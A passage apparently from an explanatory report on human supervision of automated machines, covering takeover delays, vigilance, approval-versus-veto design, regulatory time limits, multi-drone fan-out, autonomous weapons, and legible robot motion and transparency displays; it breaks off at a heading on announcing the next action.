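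Drivers took over after about 2.2 seconds on average with the touchscreen task and 1.5 seconds without it. (The paper's results section reverses these two figures, but its abstract and conclusions both state that the touchscreen slowed people down.) They took 2.4 seconds on straight roads and 1.5 seconds in bends, where a car that stops steering soon heads the wrong way. This also leaves less time to correct the car's path, so most of the lane departures happened in bends despite the faster takeovers.

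After a failure, drivers also looked more at the dashboard. When they had only the road to watch, the share of their fixations on the dashboard, wheel and lap area rose from 19% to 33% in the first two seconds. They were probably checking whether the automation was still on, as pilots do when they ask "What is it doing?" This check takes drivers' eyes off the road just when they need to steer.

### Slow failures do not give as much extra time as they seem to

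Mole and colleagues varied how quickly a silent failure became dangerous. Twenty people supervised a simulated car on a bend, and at some point the software added an error to its steering. Depending on the size of the error, the car would leave the lane after anything from about two seconds to almost twenty if nobody intervened. For the average driver, the researchers' results amount to:

response time = 0.64 × time until the car leaves the lane − 0.33 seconds

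| Time until the car leaves the lane | Average response time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 4 s | 2.2 s | 1.8 s |
| 8 s | 4.8 s | 3.2 s |

For each extra second before the car left the lane, drivers therefore took about two-thirds of a second longer to respond, which left them only about a third of a second more to correct its course. The odds formula suggests they took longer because a car that drifts slowly provides less evidence per second. Mole and colleagues similarly suggest that drivers respond once the error they have seen adds up to a certain amount.

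Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but conditions were almost ideal. The car travelled at about 18 mph with no traffic, and people met one failure after another. The researchers used their results to predict how often new drivers would respond too late, defined as with less than half a second left. For failures that would take the car out of its lane in two seconds, they predicted late responses 1.3% of the time, or 4.4% if the driver was also doing an auditory memory task.

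The prediction is very sensitive to delay. Zhang and colleagues found that people take about a second longer at their first takeover than at their second. When Mole and colleagues added that second for two typical bends, one on a rural road and one on a motorway, more than 75% of failures were predicted to end with the car out of its lane. The exact percentage is not very reliable, because it extrapolates from a slow simulated car to a fast real one. But any safety case that relies on a response within one or two seconds leaves almost no margin for the extra delay when a driver is surprised.

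Choosing quicker supervisors would help only partly. About 61% of the variation in how much time drivers had left came from the same person responding differently from one failure to the next, compared with 35% from differences between people.

### Why supervisors notice late

Part of the delay occurs because faults are rare, as the odds formula predicts. Psychologists have found three other causes, which are easy to confuse because any of them can make a supervisor miss the same fault.

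Attention declines during long watches. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines. For two hours, his participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps. They pressed a key whenever it made a double step, which it did about 24 times an hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. The task involved no automation, and the double steps were easy to see for anyone paying attention.

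Driving studies show a similar decline. The trade publication Electronics360 reports an experiment in which 60 people spent 40 minutes watching for hazards that a simulated automated car could not detect. Their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% during the drive.

People can also rely too much on automation that usually works. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. Participants had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught 33% of its misses when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. They monitored the gauges very well when that was their only task. This suggests that they were still able to pay attention to the gauges but gave their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more. A supervisor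 with other duties may do the same, and this will seem sensible most of the time because the automation usually works.

This reliance can grow over weeks. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, describes a study that lent cars to 20 drivers. Ten had a car that kept its speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, and ten had one that also stayed in its lane. With groups this small, the study is better evidence that attention slips with familiarity than of how much it slips.

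A third problem is loss of situation awareness, which can affect people who are still watching. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a series of navigation decisions for a car journey. Help from an expert system (a program that recommends decisions) ranged from none to full automation, in which the program made every decision. When the program failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to make the next decision than those who had been working manually. They had perceived the relevant information about as well but had understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from making decisions to watching the program make them.

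This is probably closest to what happened on the test track, where drivers looked at an obstacle and didn't act on it. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), a follow-up by the same research group, examined 54 of those drivers. Drivers who crashed tended to have looked less at the road ahead earlier in the drive or to have responded slowly to attention reminders. But staring at the centre of the road was also associated with crashing, so a camera that checks only whether the driver is facing forward would miss some of the people most at risk.

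### Training and partial manual control

People respond faster with practice. In Louw and colleagues' experiment, drivers took 2.2 seconds to respond to the first failure of a given kind in each drive, 1.7 seconds to the second and 1.6 seconds to the third. Some of this improvement must come from expecting another failure soon, and that part may disappear when the next failure is a year away.

Experiencing an automated system's failures seems to prepare people better than hearing about them. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) trained 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make mistakes during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the mistakes checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not completely. More than a quarter of the drivers on the test track crashed even though they had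 received careful explanations of what their car could not do.

Giving people some of the work back also helps. Parasuraman and two other colleagues (1996) repeated the engine-monitoring task, but partway through they returned it to manual control for ten minutes for some participants. Everyone had been poor at catching the automation's failures until then. Those who had the manual period caught significantly more failures afterward, while those who stayed with automation throughout did not show the same improvement. Endsley and Kiris found that people kept more situation awareness at intermediate levels of automation, where they still took part in the decisions.

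Some cars have cooperative steering, which lets the driver steer without switching the automation off. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of these cars were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing a pickup with a trailer, and 48% less likely if the pickup was weaving. The survey didn't measure what drivers actually do, and people who like to stay involved may also prefer these cars.

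Drivers can be required to keep their hands on the wheel without being given any of the steering. The reminders in Victor and colleagues' experiments kept drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but the car still did all the driving, and the drivers who crashed were waiting for it to steer.

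## Choosing between approval before action and a veto during it

The choice between approval and a veto depends on how the time a supervisor needs to intervene (the intervention time) compares with the time the situation allows (the time budget). For example, a driver who is waiting for the car to steer may still have time to grab the wheel, depending on how far away the obstacle is. A designer can find the point after which nobody can undo the harm, measure the time budget, compare it with the intervention time, and then choose between approval and a veto.

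### Comparing the time available with the time needed

The point of no return often comes well before the harm. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall must start braking about 48 metres away to stop in time. If a designer sets the deadline for intervention at that point, the deadline already allows for braking, so the intervention time should not include it. If the deadline is the moment of impact, the intervention time should include braking. Counting the braking twice makes a workable design look unworkable, and leaving it out is dangerous because the supervisor may intervene too late to stop the car.

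The time budget runs from the first sign of trouble that the supervisor can see to that deadline. If the drone's video arrives two seconds late, the supervisor has two seconds less to intervene, because the delay doesn't postpone the strike. Some faults give no visible sign before the harm, so the supervisor has no time to prevent it, however slowly the machine works.

Suppose a drone will hit the wrong vehicle 12 seconds after its turn toward that vehicle appears on the supervisor's screen. In trials, supervisors turn the drone away in 6 seconds on average, but one in 20 needs more than 12. About 5% of the wrong attacks would go ahead, even though the average response takes only half the time available. The designer therefore needs to know how often supervisors respond too late. The trials should also use realistic time limits and faults that participants don't expect, because both affect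 how quickly people respond.

The choice then depends on whether the machine can safely wait.

| | The machine can wait safely | Waiting is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor can nearly always intervene in time | Either design works, and a veto costs less time | Veto |
| The supervisor often cannot | Approval | Neither design works unless the machine changes |

In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) consider approval before action more appropriate for separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. They recommend human-on-the-loop supervision, in which a person monitors the system and can veto its actions, where people may not decide fast enough and don't need to approve everything. However, someone who is too slow to approve an action may also be too slow to veto it.

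One machine can need different designs for different actions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The paper calls the human-in-the-loop role constitutive, or a gate, because the process cannot produce a result without the person. It calls the human-on-the-loop role corrective, or a switch. A mandatory signature is therefore a gate even if signing has become routine, and a 30-second chance to veto is a switch. The paper accepts that putting a person in either role doesn't by itself make their supervision effective.

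Some systems could switch between the two designs as the time available changes. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, favour machines whose autonomy people can adjust during operation, and point out that requiring human input at every step can create a bottleneck. But if a system switches modes, the supervisor's silence would block an action under approval and allow it under a veto. A supervisor who wrongly believes the machine is waiting for approval may therefore let it act without meaning to.

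### What a delay costs

In this example with invented figures, a machine performs ten actions a second while a supervisor watches with a veto. The supervisor needs 2.2 seconds to recognise a wrong goal, as in the earlier glimpse example, and another 1.5 seconds to decide, press the button and bring the machine to a halt. The machine completes 37 actions in those 3.7 seconds. If it was moving files into the wrong folder, someone can move the 37 files back, but if it was deleting files that have no backup, those 37 are lost and the veto protects only the files that remain.

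When every action needs approval, the machine waits while the supervisor decides. If it has 1,000 actions to perform in a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, the supervisor spends 5.6 hours checking work that the machine would finish in 100 seconds on its own. This delay only reduces throughput if nothing gets worse in the meantime, but it is dangerous if the machine is waiting for approval to close a valve on a leaking gas pipe.

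Reviewing only the riskiest 5% of actions would take 17 minutes, but something has to pick out those 50 actions first. Suppose ten of the day's actions are harmful and nine of them are among those 50. A supervisor who recognises 80% of the harmful actions they check will stop about seven. Checking all 1,000 actions would stop eight if the supervisor stayed equally alert for 5.6 hours. If they recognised less than 72% of the harmful actions during the full check, it would stop fewer than the short one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of this kind of decline, as repeated requests wear people down until they approve by reflex.

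### Stopping before being sure

The 2.2 seconds in the veto example assume that the supervisor waits until they are 95% sure the goal is wrong. They could often stop the machine much sooner. Let C be the cost of a needless stop, L the harm of not stopping a machine with the wrong goal, and p the probability that the goal is wrong. Stopping risks a cost of C with probability 1 − p, and carrying on risks a harm of L with probability p. Stopping is therefore better on average when:

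p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. A supervisor who starts with a 1% suspicion has odds of 1 to 99 and needs odds of 1 to 9 to act. Four glimpses raise the odds to 16 to 99, or about 14%, so the supervisor can act after 0.8 seconds instead of 2.2. The machine then completes 23 actions before it halts, instead of 37.

A lower threshold for stopping machines leads to more needless stops. If a supervisor stops machines when 14% sure that something is wrong, about six in every seven will have been working properly. Stopping all seven is still worthwhile, because the six needless stops lose 6C in total, while the seventh prevents harm worth 9C. Waiting for 95% certainty makes sense only if a needless stop is 19 times as bad as the harm that stopping might prevent.

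The formula compares stopping now with not stopping at all, so it leaves out the option of waiting. If the harm would come all at once, as with a drone strike, the supervisor may do better to keep watching until the last moment when a stop would still work, and apply the threshold then. If the machine does a little harm with every action, more harm occurs while the supervisor watches. If a late stop can prevent only half the harm, the designer should halve L, which raises the threshold in the example from 10% to 18%.

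Supervisors may also weigh the consequences differently from their employer. A supervisor who is reprimanded for every unnecessary halt has much more to lose from one than the organisation does, and will wait longer than the organisation would want.

Designers can lower C by making stops less disruptive. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends a process, from an intervention that changes the process temporarily and then lets the machine resume. Its main example is a self-parking car. A driver who sees a group of small children coming can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the soil around a tree, she can briefly take over the steering or have the car turn sooner just this once.

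Suppose a pause costs a third as much as a full stop. L is then 27 times C, the threshold falls to 3.6%, and two glimpses are enough, so the supervisor can act after 0.4 seconds. Herrmann wants such interventions to end automatically, so that nobody can forget to switch the machine back to normal. That suits the case of the children, but it would be dangerous when the supervisor suspects the machine has the wrong goal, because the machine might resume pursuing that goal. In that case, the pause should last until a person ends it. Herrmann bases his proposal on examples and earlier literature, so it is still unclear whether people would intervene sooner with such controls.

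### Rules that fix a time

Regulators in some industries have written specific times, in minutes or seconds, into their rules. A nuclear plant's safety case may rely on operators to act after a fault, for example by opening a valve. Engineers call this a credited operator action. Under the British nuclear regulator's Safety Assessment Principles, protection should start automatically against fast-acting faults, typically those that would need a response within 30 minutes. Under American guidance, which is more case by case, plant owners compare the time available for an action with the time operators need, then show in trials that crews can complete the action in time.

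*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their own lane, calls a request for the driver to take over a transition demand. If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which can bring it to a stop. Ordinarily, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, it travels about 360 metres in that time. As soon as it issues the demand, the car must also switch off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else, which should make the demand harder to miss.

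In German simulator research, nine in ten heavily distracted drivers had their hands and feet ready within ten seconds, but fewer than nine in ten had checked the mirror and their speed by then. The regulation doesn't guarantee the driver ten seconds in every situation. When a collision is imminent, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre by itself, and after a severe failure it may start the minimum risk manoeuvre without giving the driver time to take over.

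Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union must monitor their systems in real time and raise alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. They must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, and must have automatic controls that block orders exceeding set limits on price or size. An algorithm that places ten orders a second could place 50 before the supervisor gets an alert, so the firm has to rely on the automatic controls until then.

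| Rule | What the time governs | Time | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear principles | How soon a design may rely on an operator | About 30 minutes | Automatic protection has already started |
| UN Regulation 157 | How soon the car may stop waiting for the driver | 10 seconds in ordinary cases | The car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre |
| EU trading rules | How late an alert may appear | 5 seconds | Trading continues within automatic limits |

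A designer can't apply one of these numbers to another kind of machine, because the first two are time reserved for a person, while the third is a limit on a delay the person has to cope with. Each industry also relies on automatic systems to handle the dangers that develop fastest.

Some newer rules cover cars that may have no driver to alert. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online database of vehicle rules, lists the new regulation as number 185. If nobody in the car can take over, allowing time for a takeover doesn't help, and safety depends much more on the checks authorities make before the car goes on the road.

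### One supervisor, several machines

So far the supervisor has had only one machine to watch. Employers often hope to give each supervisor several, and the number that one person can control effectively is the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), related it to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes. A common form of the equation is:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

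Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore it to acceptable performance. If each robot works for 300 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of attention, one person can supervise six robots, a fan-out of 6, because they can attend to five others before the first needs attention again.

This assumes that the robots take turns neatly and that the person notices every problem at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting for attention:

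fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example also waits for 60 seconds, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for help in a study of 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Once someone turned to a drone that needed help, they took 81.5 seconds on average to deal with it. Drones waited an average of 35.0 seconds when the person was busy with another drone, and 263.7 seconds when the person hadn't noticed the problem. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the proportions are more informative than the seconds. In the busier of two scenarios, allowing for the waits reduced the estimated fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) by 36% to 67%, depending on the display.

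Even the most automated version brought a 36% reduction. In that version, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself when the rules of engagement allowed, and the supervisor had 30 seconds to veto each action. Supervisors no longer had to give the firing commands, but they still had to notice when a drone needed a new route.

People struggled most with a display that highlighted busy periods in advance and recommended changes to the schedule. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. But only three people used each version, so the experiment is much better evidence that unnoticed problems matter than that any one display is best.

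*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common simple formulas overestimated how many robots people could handle. The paper's own model separates how long a robot can operate by itself from how long the person thinks it can. The further apart the two are, the fewer robots the person handles in practice.

Designers still use the basic formula to choose fleet sizes. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Launching a recharged drone took about 5 seconds, flying one by hand 38 seconds and planning new routes 51 seconds. Half of the interactions were launches, so these figures give a fan-out of 9 to 12. The calculation includes some time for the pilot to grasp a drone's situation (five seconds for launches and manual control), but none for queues or unnoticed problems.

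For safety, the average workload matters less than what happens when two problems coincide. Suppose each intervention takes 8 seconds and must be finished within 12 seconds of a drone going wrong. If two drones go wrong together, the supervisor saves the first but finishes with the second after 16 seconds, which is too late. This can happen even to a supervisor who seems to have plenty of spare time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator looking after ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but notes that these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once. At the higher figure, if alerts came at random, the operator would already be busy when about three in ten of them arrived.

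The robots in that estimate could pause while they waited, so a queue would mainly reduce throughput. Under human-on-the-loop supervision, every machine in the queue keeps acting, which also changes which one the supervisor should help first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which studies software agents that share one person's attention, cites a scheduling result called Smith's rule. If all the questions take equally long to answer and the agents have nothing else to do, the person should answer the most important ones first. With vetoes, the supervisor will often do better to start with the machine that is closest to its point of no return but can still be stopped.

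### When the time budget is too short

If the supervisor cannot intervene in time and the machine cannot safely wait for approval, the designer has to change the machine. The simplest change is to slow it down. A car that halves its speed takes twice as long to reach an obstacle. The supervisor won't keep all of the extra time. In Mole and colleagues' simulator, drivers used up about two-thirds of each additional second before responding. Slowing down also gives up some of the speed people wanted from the machine, and competitors may not slow theirs.

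A pause can help even if nobody intervenes during it. On 6 May 2010, the price of the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, fell more than 5% in under five minutes amid heavy automated trading. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, selling pressure eased during the halt, more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

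No supervisor could have worked out in five seconds why the market was falling, so the episode supports automatic pauses more than human vetoes. The pause also applied to only one market, and many individual shares kept falling, with some trading at a cent or less. A pause works best when someone has authority over all the machines that could make matters worse, but the exchange had authority only over its own.

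People can also set limits in advance on where a machine may go, how long it may run or how much it may spend. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement and suggest it may still work where software acts too fast for people to react. Hobbs and Li describe a technical version called run time assurance, in which a simple program that engineers fully understand monitors the commands from a more complex controller and changes any that would break a safety limit. The program does not need to infer the controller's goal to do this.

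A weakness of limits is that a system may pursue a wrong goal without breaking any of them. A boundary around a valley will keep drones inside it, but won't prevent one from attacking an ambulance there. People set limits based on what they foresee going wrong, so somebody has to revise them with experience. Baum and Laux consider a limit that nobody can revisit to be part of the design and no longer a form of human control.

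A machine can instead go to a safe state whenever the supervisor doesn't respond. This works well for a warehouse robot, which can usually just stand still. It is harder for a car in the fast lane, so UN Regulation 157 permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during its minimum risk manoeuvre. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. Someone who wants to disable a machine may also only need to trigger its safe state.

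The last option is to remove the person from real-time control, as the F-16 fighter's ground-collision system does. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It entered service in 2014, and Hobbs and Li say it has saved 13 pilots.

Several features make this case unusually favourable. Hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground, so the system's goal is very unlikely to be wrong. It acts only after a pilot would normally have pulled up, so it does not interfere with deliberate low flying. The manoeuvre is also simple enough for pilots to understand. Even so, one pilot in earlier research thought pilots would probably turn the system off if it made a single mistake.

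Methnani and colleagues raise the usual objection that people removed from a task lose the skill and awareness they would need if the automation failed. This applies much less to the F-16, where the pilot normally flies the aircraft and the machine takes over for a few seconds, than to a machine that does the whole job until it breaks down and a person has to take over.

### Weapons that act at machine speed

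The dispute over autonomous weapons is partly about whether a machine should be allowed to act without a person's approval when its action may kill someone. The case for allowing it is strongest in defence against missiles. Suppose ten missiles appear 24 km from a ship and travel at 600 metres a second, so that they arrive in 40 seconds. If a person needs 8 seconds to approve each shot, the ship can fire at no more than five of them in that time. A supervisor with a veto could let the system fire at all ten and switch it off if it began firing at friendly aircraft, though probably too late to save the first aircraft.

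The United States has also argued that approval can be an empty formality. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes its delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator who reflexively presses a button whenever the weapon recommends a strike exercises little judgement. The delegation also said that people can exercise judgement through automation. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as being able to override the machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the weapon to perform properly. The American position relies heavily on indirect control, and so on whether tests resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used.

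An accident in the Iraq war shows that human approval may achieve little under time pressure. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. The crew made the decision, but had little to go on besides the system's mistaken classification. The accident doesn't support removing people, though, because the system made the original error and would presumably have fired without them.

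Opponents of these weapons differ in how much they would prohibit. Firlej and Taeihagh note that leading robotics and AI researchers have called on the UN to ban "killer robots". In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a narrower ban, covering autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the situation, along with human supervisors who can intervene in time. Most of these requirements are limits set in advance, and a ship's missile defence could meet many of them even if nobody could approve each shot.

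Another objection is that if both sides have such weapons, they could set off an escalation that neither government intended, much as trading algorithms can drive down a market. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, made this argument in *Army of None* (2018). The futures exchange could halt everyone who traded on it for five seconds, but no one has that authority over two opposing armies. Each side might also be reluctant to slow its own weapons for fear that the other would not. No known war has begun this way, so the size of the risk is uncertain, but it is a reason not to treat speed as purely a technical advantage.

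The argument from speed also applies to fewer weapons than people sometimes suggest. If a drone spends ten minutes searching for scattered tanks and cannot get approval before it chooses a new one, the obstacle is more likely to be a lost radio link or a shortage of supervisors than a lack of time. An army could require the drone to break off whenever it loses contact, but some tanks would then escape when the enemy jams the signal.

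## Making a machine's intentions quicker to recognise

Designers who cannot slow a machine down may still be able to help its supervisor by making its goal easier to recognise. In terms of the odds formula, they can put more evidence into each glimpse, or they can provide a single strong cue that brings the supervisor much closer to certainty at once.

In the earlier example, a supervisor who began with a 1% suspicion that the goal was wrong needed eleven glimpses, or 2.2 seconds, because each glimpse doubled the odds. If the machine moved so that each glimpse quadrupled the odds, six glimpses, or 1.2 seconds, would be enough. Alternatively, the movement could stay the same but be accompanied by a cue that is 100 times as likely when the goal is wrong as when it is right. The cue would move the odds from 1:99 to 100:99, which is almost even, and the supervisor would then need five more glimpses,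 or 1.0 second.

The cue saves the full 1.2 seconds only if the supervisor takes it in instantly. People in Malle and Holbrook's experiments needed about a second and a half to read and answer a short question about something they had already seen. A supervisor who looked away from the machine for that long to read a cue would be slower than with no cue.

| Method | What it shows | When | Main cost |
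|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated movement | Which target the machine is heading for | Early in the movement | A longer path, which can look like a fault |
| Display of goals and reasons | Current goal, reasons, expected results | Whenever the supervisor looks | Reading time, and attention taken from the machine |
| Advance notice | The next action | Before it starts | The machine has to plan ahead and may have to wait |
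| Force on the controls | The direction and strength of the current command | As the machine gives the command | The supervisor has to keep a hand or foot on the control |

### Movement that reveals its goal

When two cups stand close together, a robot hand's straight path to one is nearly the same as its straight path to the other. Someone watching may not know which cup the robot is reaching for until its hand has almost arrived. If the hand swings out to the right first, they can tell much sooner that it is reaching for the right-hand cup.

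*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) calls the second movement more legible and the first more predictable. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. A supervisor who approved the right-hand cup may find the straight path more natural, but with that path they will take longer to notice if the robot is going for the wrong cup.

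Their legibility score measures how early the goal becomes clear:

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

G\* is the robot's actual goal, and P(G\* | path up to t) is the probability an observer would give that goal after watching until time t. The weight f(t) makes early moments count for more. It is often set to T − t, where T is the movement's duration, so it falls steadily to zero. The integral in the numerator adds up the weighted probabilities, and dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

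This can be approximated by checking the probability once a second. The figures below are invented, for a reach that takes four seconds.

| Time | Weight | Observer's probability, straight path | Observer's probability, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 s | 3 | 55% | 80% |
| 2 s | 2 | 70% | 90% |
| 3 s | 1 | 95% | 99% |
| Score | | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The observer ends up almost certain in both cases. The curved path scores higher mainly because of what they know after one second.

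The robot also needs a way to estimate the observer's probabilities. It can assume that observers expect efficient movement and use Bayes' rule for goals, with the length of any detour as the evidence:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ e^(−detour) × P(goal)

The detour is the distance travelled so far plus the shortest remaining route to that goal, minus the shortest route to it from the start. If both cups were equally likely to begin with and each centimetre counts as one unit, a path that is a 1 cm detour on the way to the right-hand cup but a 3 cm detour on the way to the left-hand one gives odds of e² to 1 in favour of the right-hand cup. This is about 7 to 1, or a probability of 88%. The swing to the right works because it adds a little distance on the way to the right-hand cup and much more on the way to the left-hand one. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026)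 still uses this score, based on path length.

Scoring a whole path requires the robot to plan it in advance, which is difficult when a person is also steering. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) therefore scores one action at a time, comparing how likely it would be under the intended goal and under the closest rival goal. This score is the likelihood ratio of a single glimpse, so a robot that used it to choose actions would be trying to increase the evidence per second directly.

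### How much exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tested both kinds of motion on 432 people recruited online. Their videos showed a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching for one of two nearby objects. They cropped out the person's head so that participants could not infer the goal from the person's gaze. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. Others drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the motion matched their drawing.

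The researchers gave more points for earlier correct answers and none for wrong ones. Exaggerated paths averaged 6.75 points and direct paths 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged about 2.5. Direct paths matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores. The researchers also slowed the videos, so the results can't show how many seconds a supervisor would save.

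HERB's direct path did not match people's expectations any better than its exaggerated one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One thought it would move its large hand around the other object to avoid knocking it over, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The score depends on knowing what observers consider efficient, and they may not agree about an unfamiliar machine.

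The score also has no built-in limit. In the two-cup case, swinging further out always makes the intended cup look a little more probable, so software that maximises the score will keep exaggerating. Real observers eventually wonder whether the robot is broken or going somewhere else. To prevent this, Dragan and Srinivasa capped how inefficient the path could become and called the permitted range a trust region.

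In a second experiment, 297 people each watched one of seven paths, each with a different cap. Legibility improved up to a cap of 40 (in the units of the robot's cost function) but no further, even at 320. The researchers then showed 90 other people only the first half of a movement. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the path capped at 40, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object. This is a serious drawback for a supervisor watching for faults, who may think a robot is malfunctioning when it is only exaggerating too much.

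How much a robot should exaggerate its movement also depends on what else is nearby. If three objects stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a curve to either side would suggest a neighbouring object. When there is an obstacle, the software may steer the robot closer to it than people expect to make the goal clear. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot give way or ask for clarification when its movement cannot make its intention clear.

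Recognising the goal sooner does not always make people intervene sooner. Wang and colleagues generated their exaggerated paths by maximising this same score, yet found no evidence of earlier corrections. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) lists legibility as one of seven features that might prompt someone to correct a robot, along with others such as how far it still has to go, how smoothly it is moving and how much it strays from an efficient path. Someone may know which hole a robot arm is heading for and still wait to see whether it corrects itself.

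### Displays that show goals, reasons and expected results

A display can show information that a machine's movement cannot. Researchers often divide this information into the three levels of the Situation-Awareness Agent-based Transparency model. Level 1 shows the machine's current state and goal, Level 2 adds its reasons, and Level 3 adds its predictions and their uncertainty. For the drone, the three might be "following vehicle 7", "shape and heat match the approved tank" and "in range in 12 seconds, match 70% certain". The levels roughly match the three questions that pilots most often ask about their automation.

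van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed experiments that compared more and less transparent systems in safety-critical work. From 1,714 search results up to January 2021, they found 17 suitable studies, about half of them military. In six studies people judged a machine's proposals, in five they supervised it and could intervene, and in six they only watched.

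| Measure | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Nine studies measured it and found either an improvement or no effect |
| Workload | Higher in two studies; lower or unchanged in the others that reported it |
| Accuracy | Better decisions about a machine's proposals in three studies; little effect on spotting targets while monitoring a robot |
| Response time | Faster in three studies, no clear effect in one, slower in one |

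van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency is promising when people judge proposals or supervise a machine, and that it does not seem to increase their workload. The case is weaker for people who only watch. Since transparency made responses slower in one study, a designer can't assume that showing more will save time.

Results from nuclear control rooms suggest that the effect of added information depends on its content and placement. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed operators. In the first two, operators reported less workload when information about the automation appeared next to the components it controlled. Operators also reported better situation awareness when spoken messages covered both what had failed and why, but not when they covered only what had failed.

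Adding another level can also be redundant. In a different study, a robot announced that it was turning left because it had detected an obstacle on the right, and in some cases added that this was to avoid a collision. The longer message did not improve situation awareness, probably because people had already guessed the purpose.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Every study increased transparency by adding information, so the benefits of Level 3 are hard to separate from the benefits of having more on the screen. Twelve of the 17 studies used participants who were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Some studies relied on people's ratings of their own awareness. One study used both self-ratings and factual questions asked while the task was paused, and it found an improvement only on the questions.

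Displays can also show how confident a system is in its decision. In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), participants had to avoid obstacles with help from a system that recommended a direction. Those who could see its confidence performed better, felt more in control and were more confident in the decision. A supervisor could use this information to decide which recommendations to check, provided that the system makes more mistakes when its confidence is low. If it is just as confident when it is wrong, the display will direct attention away from its errors.

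### Announcing the next action

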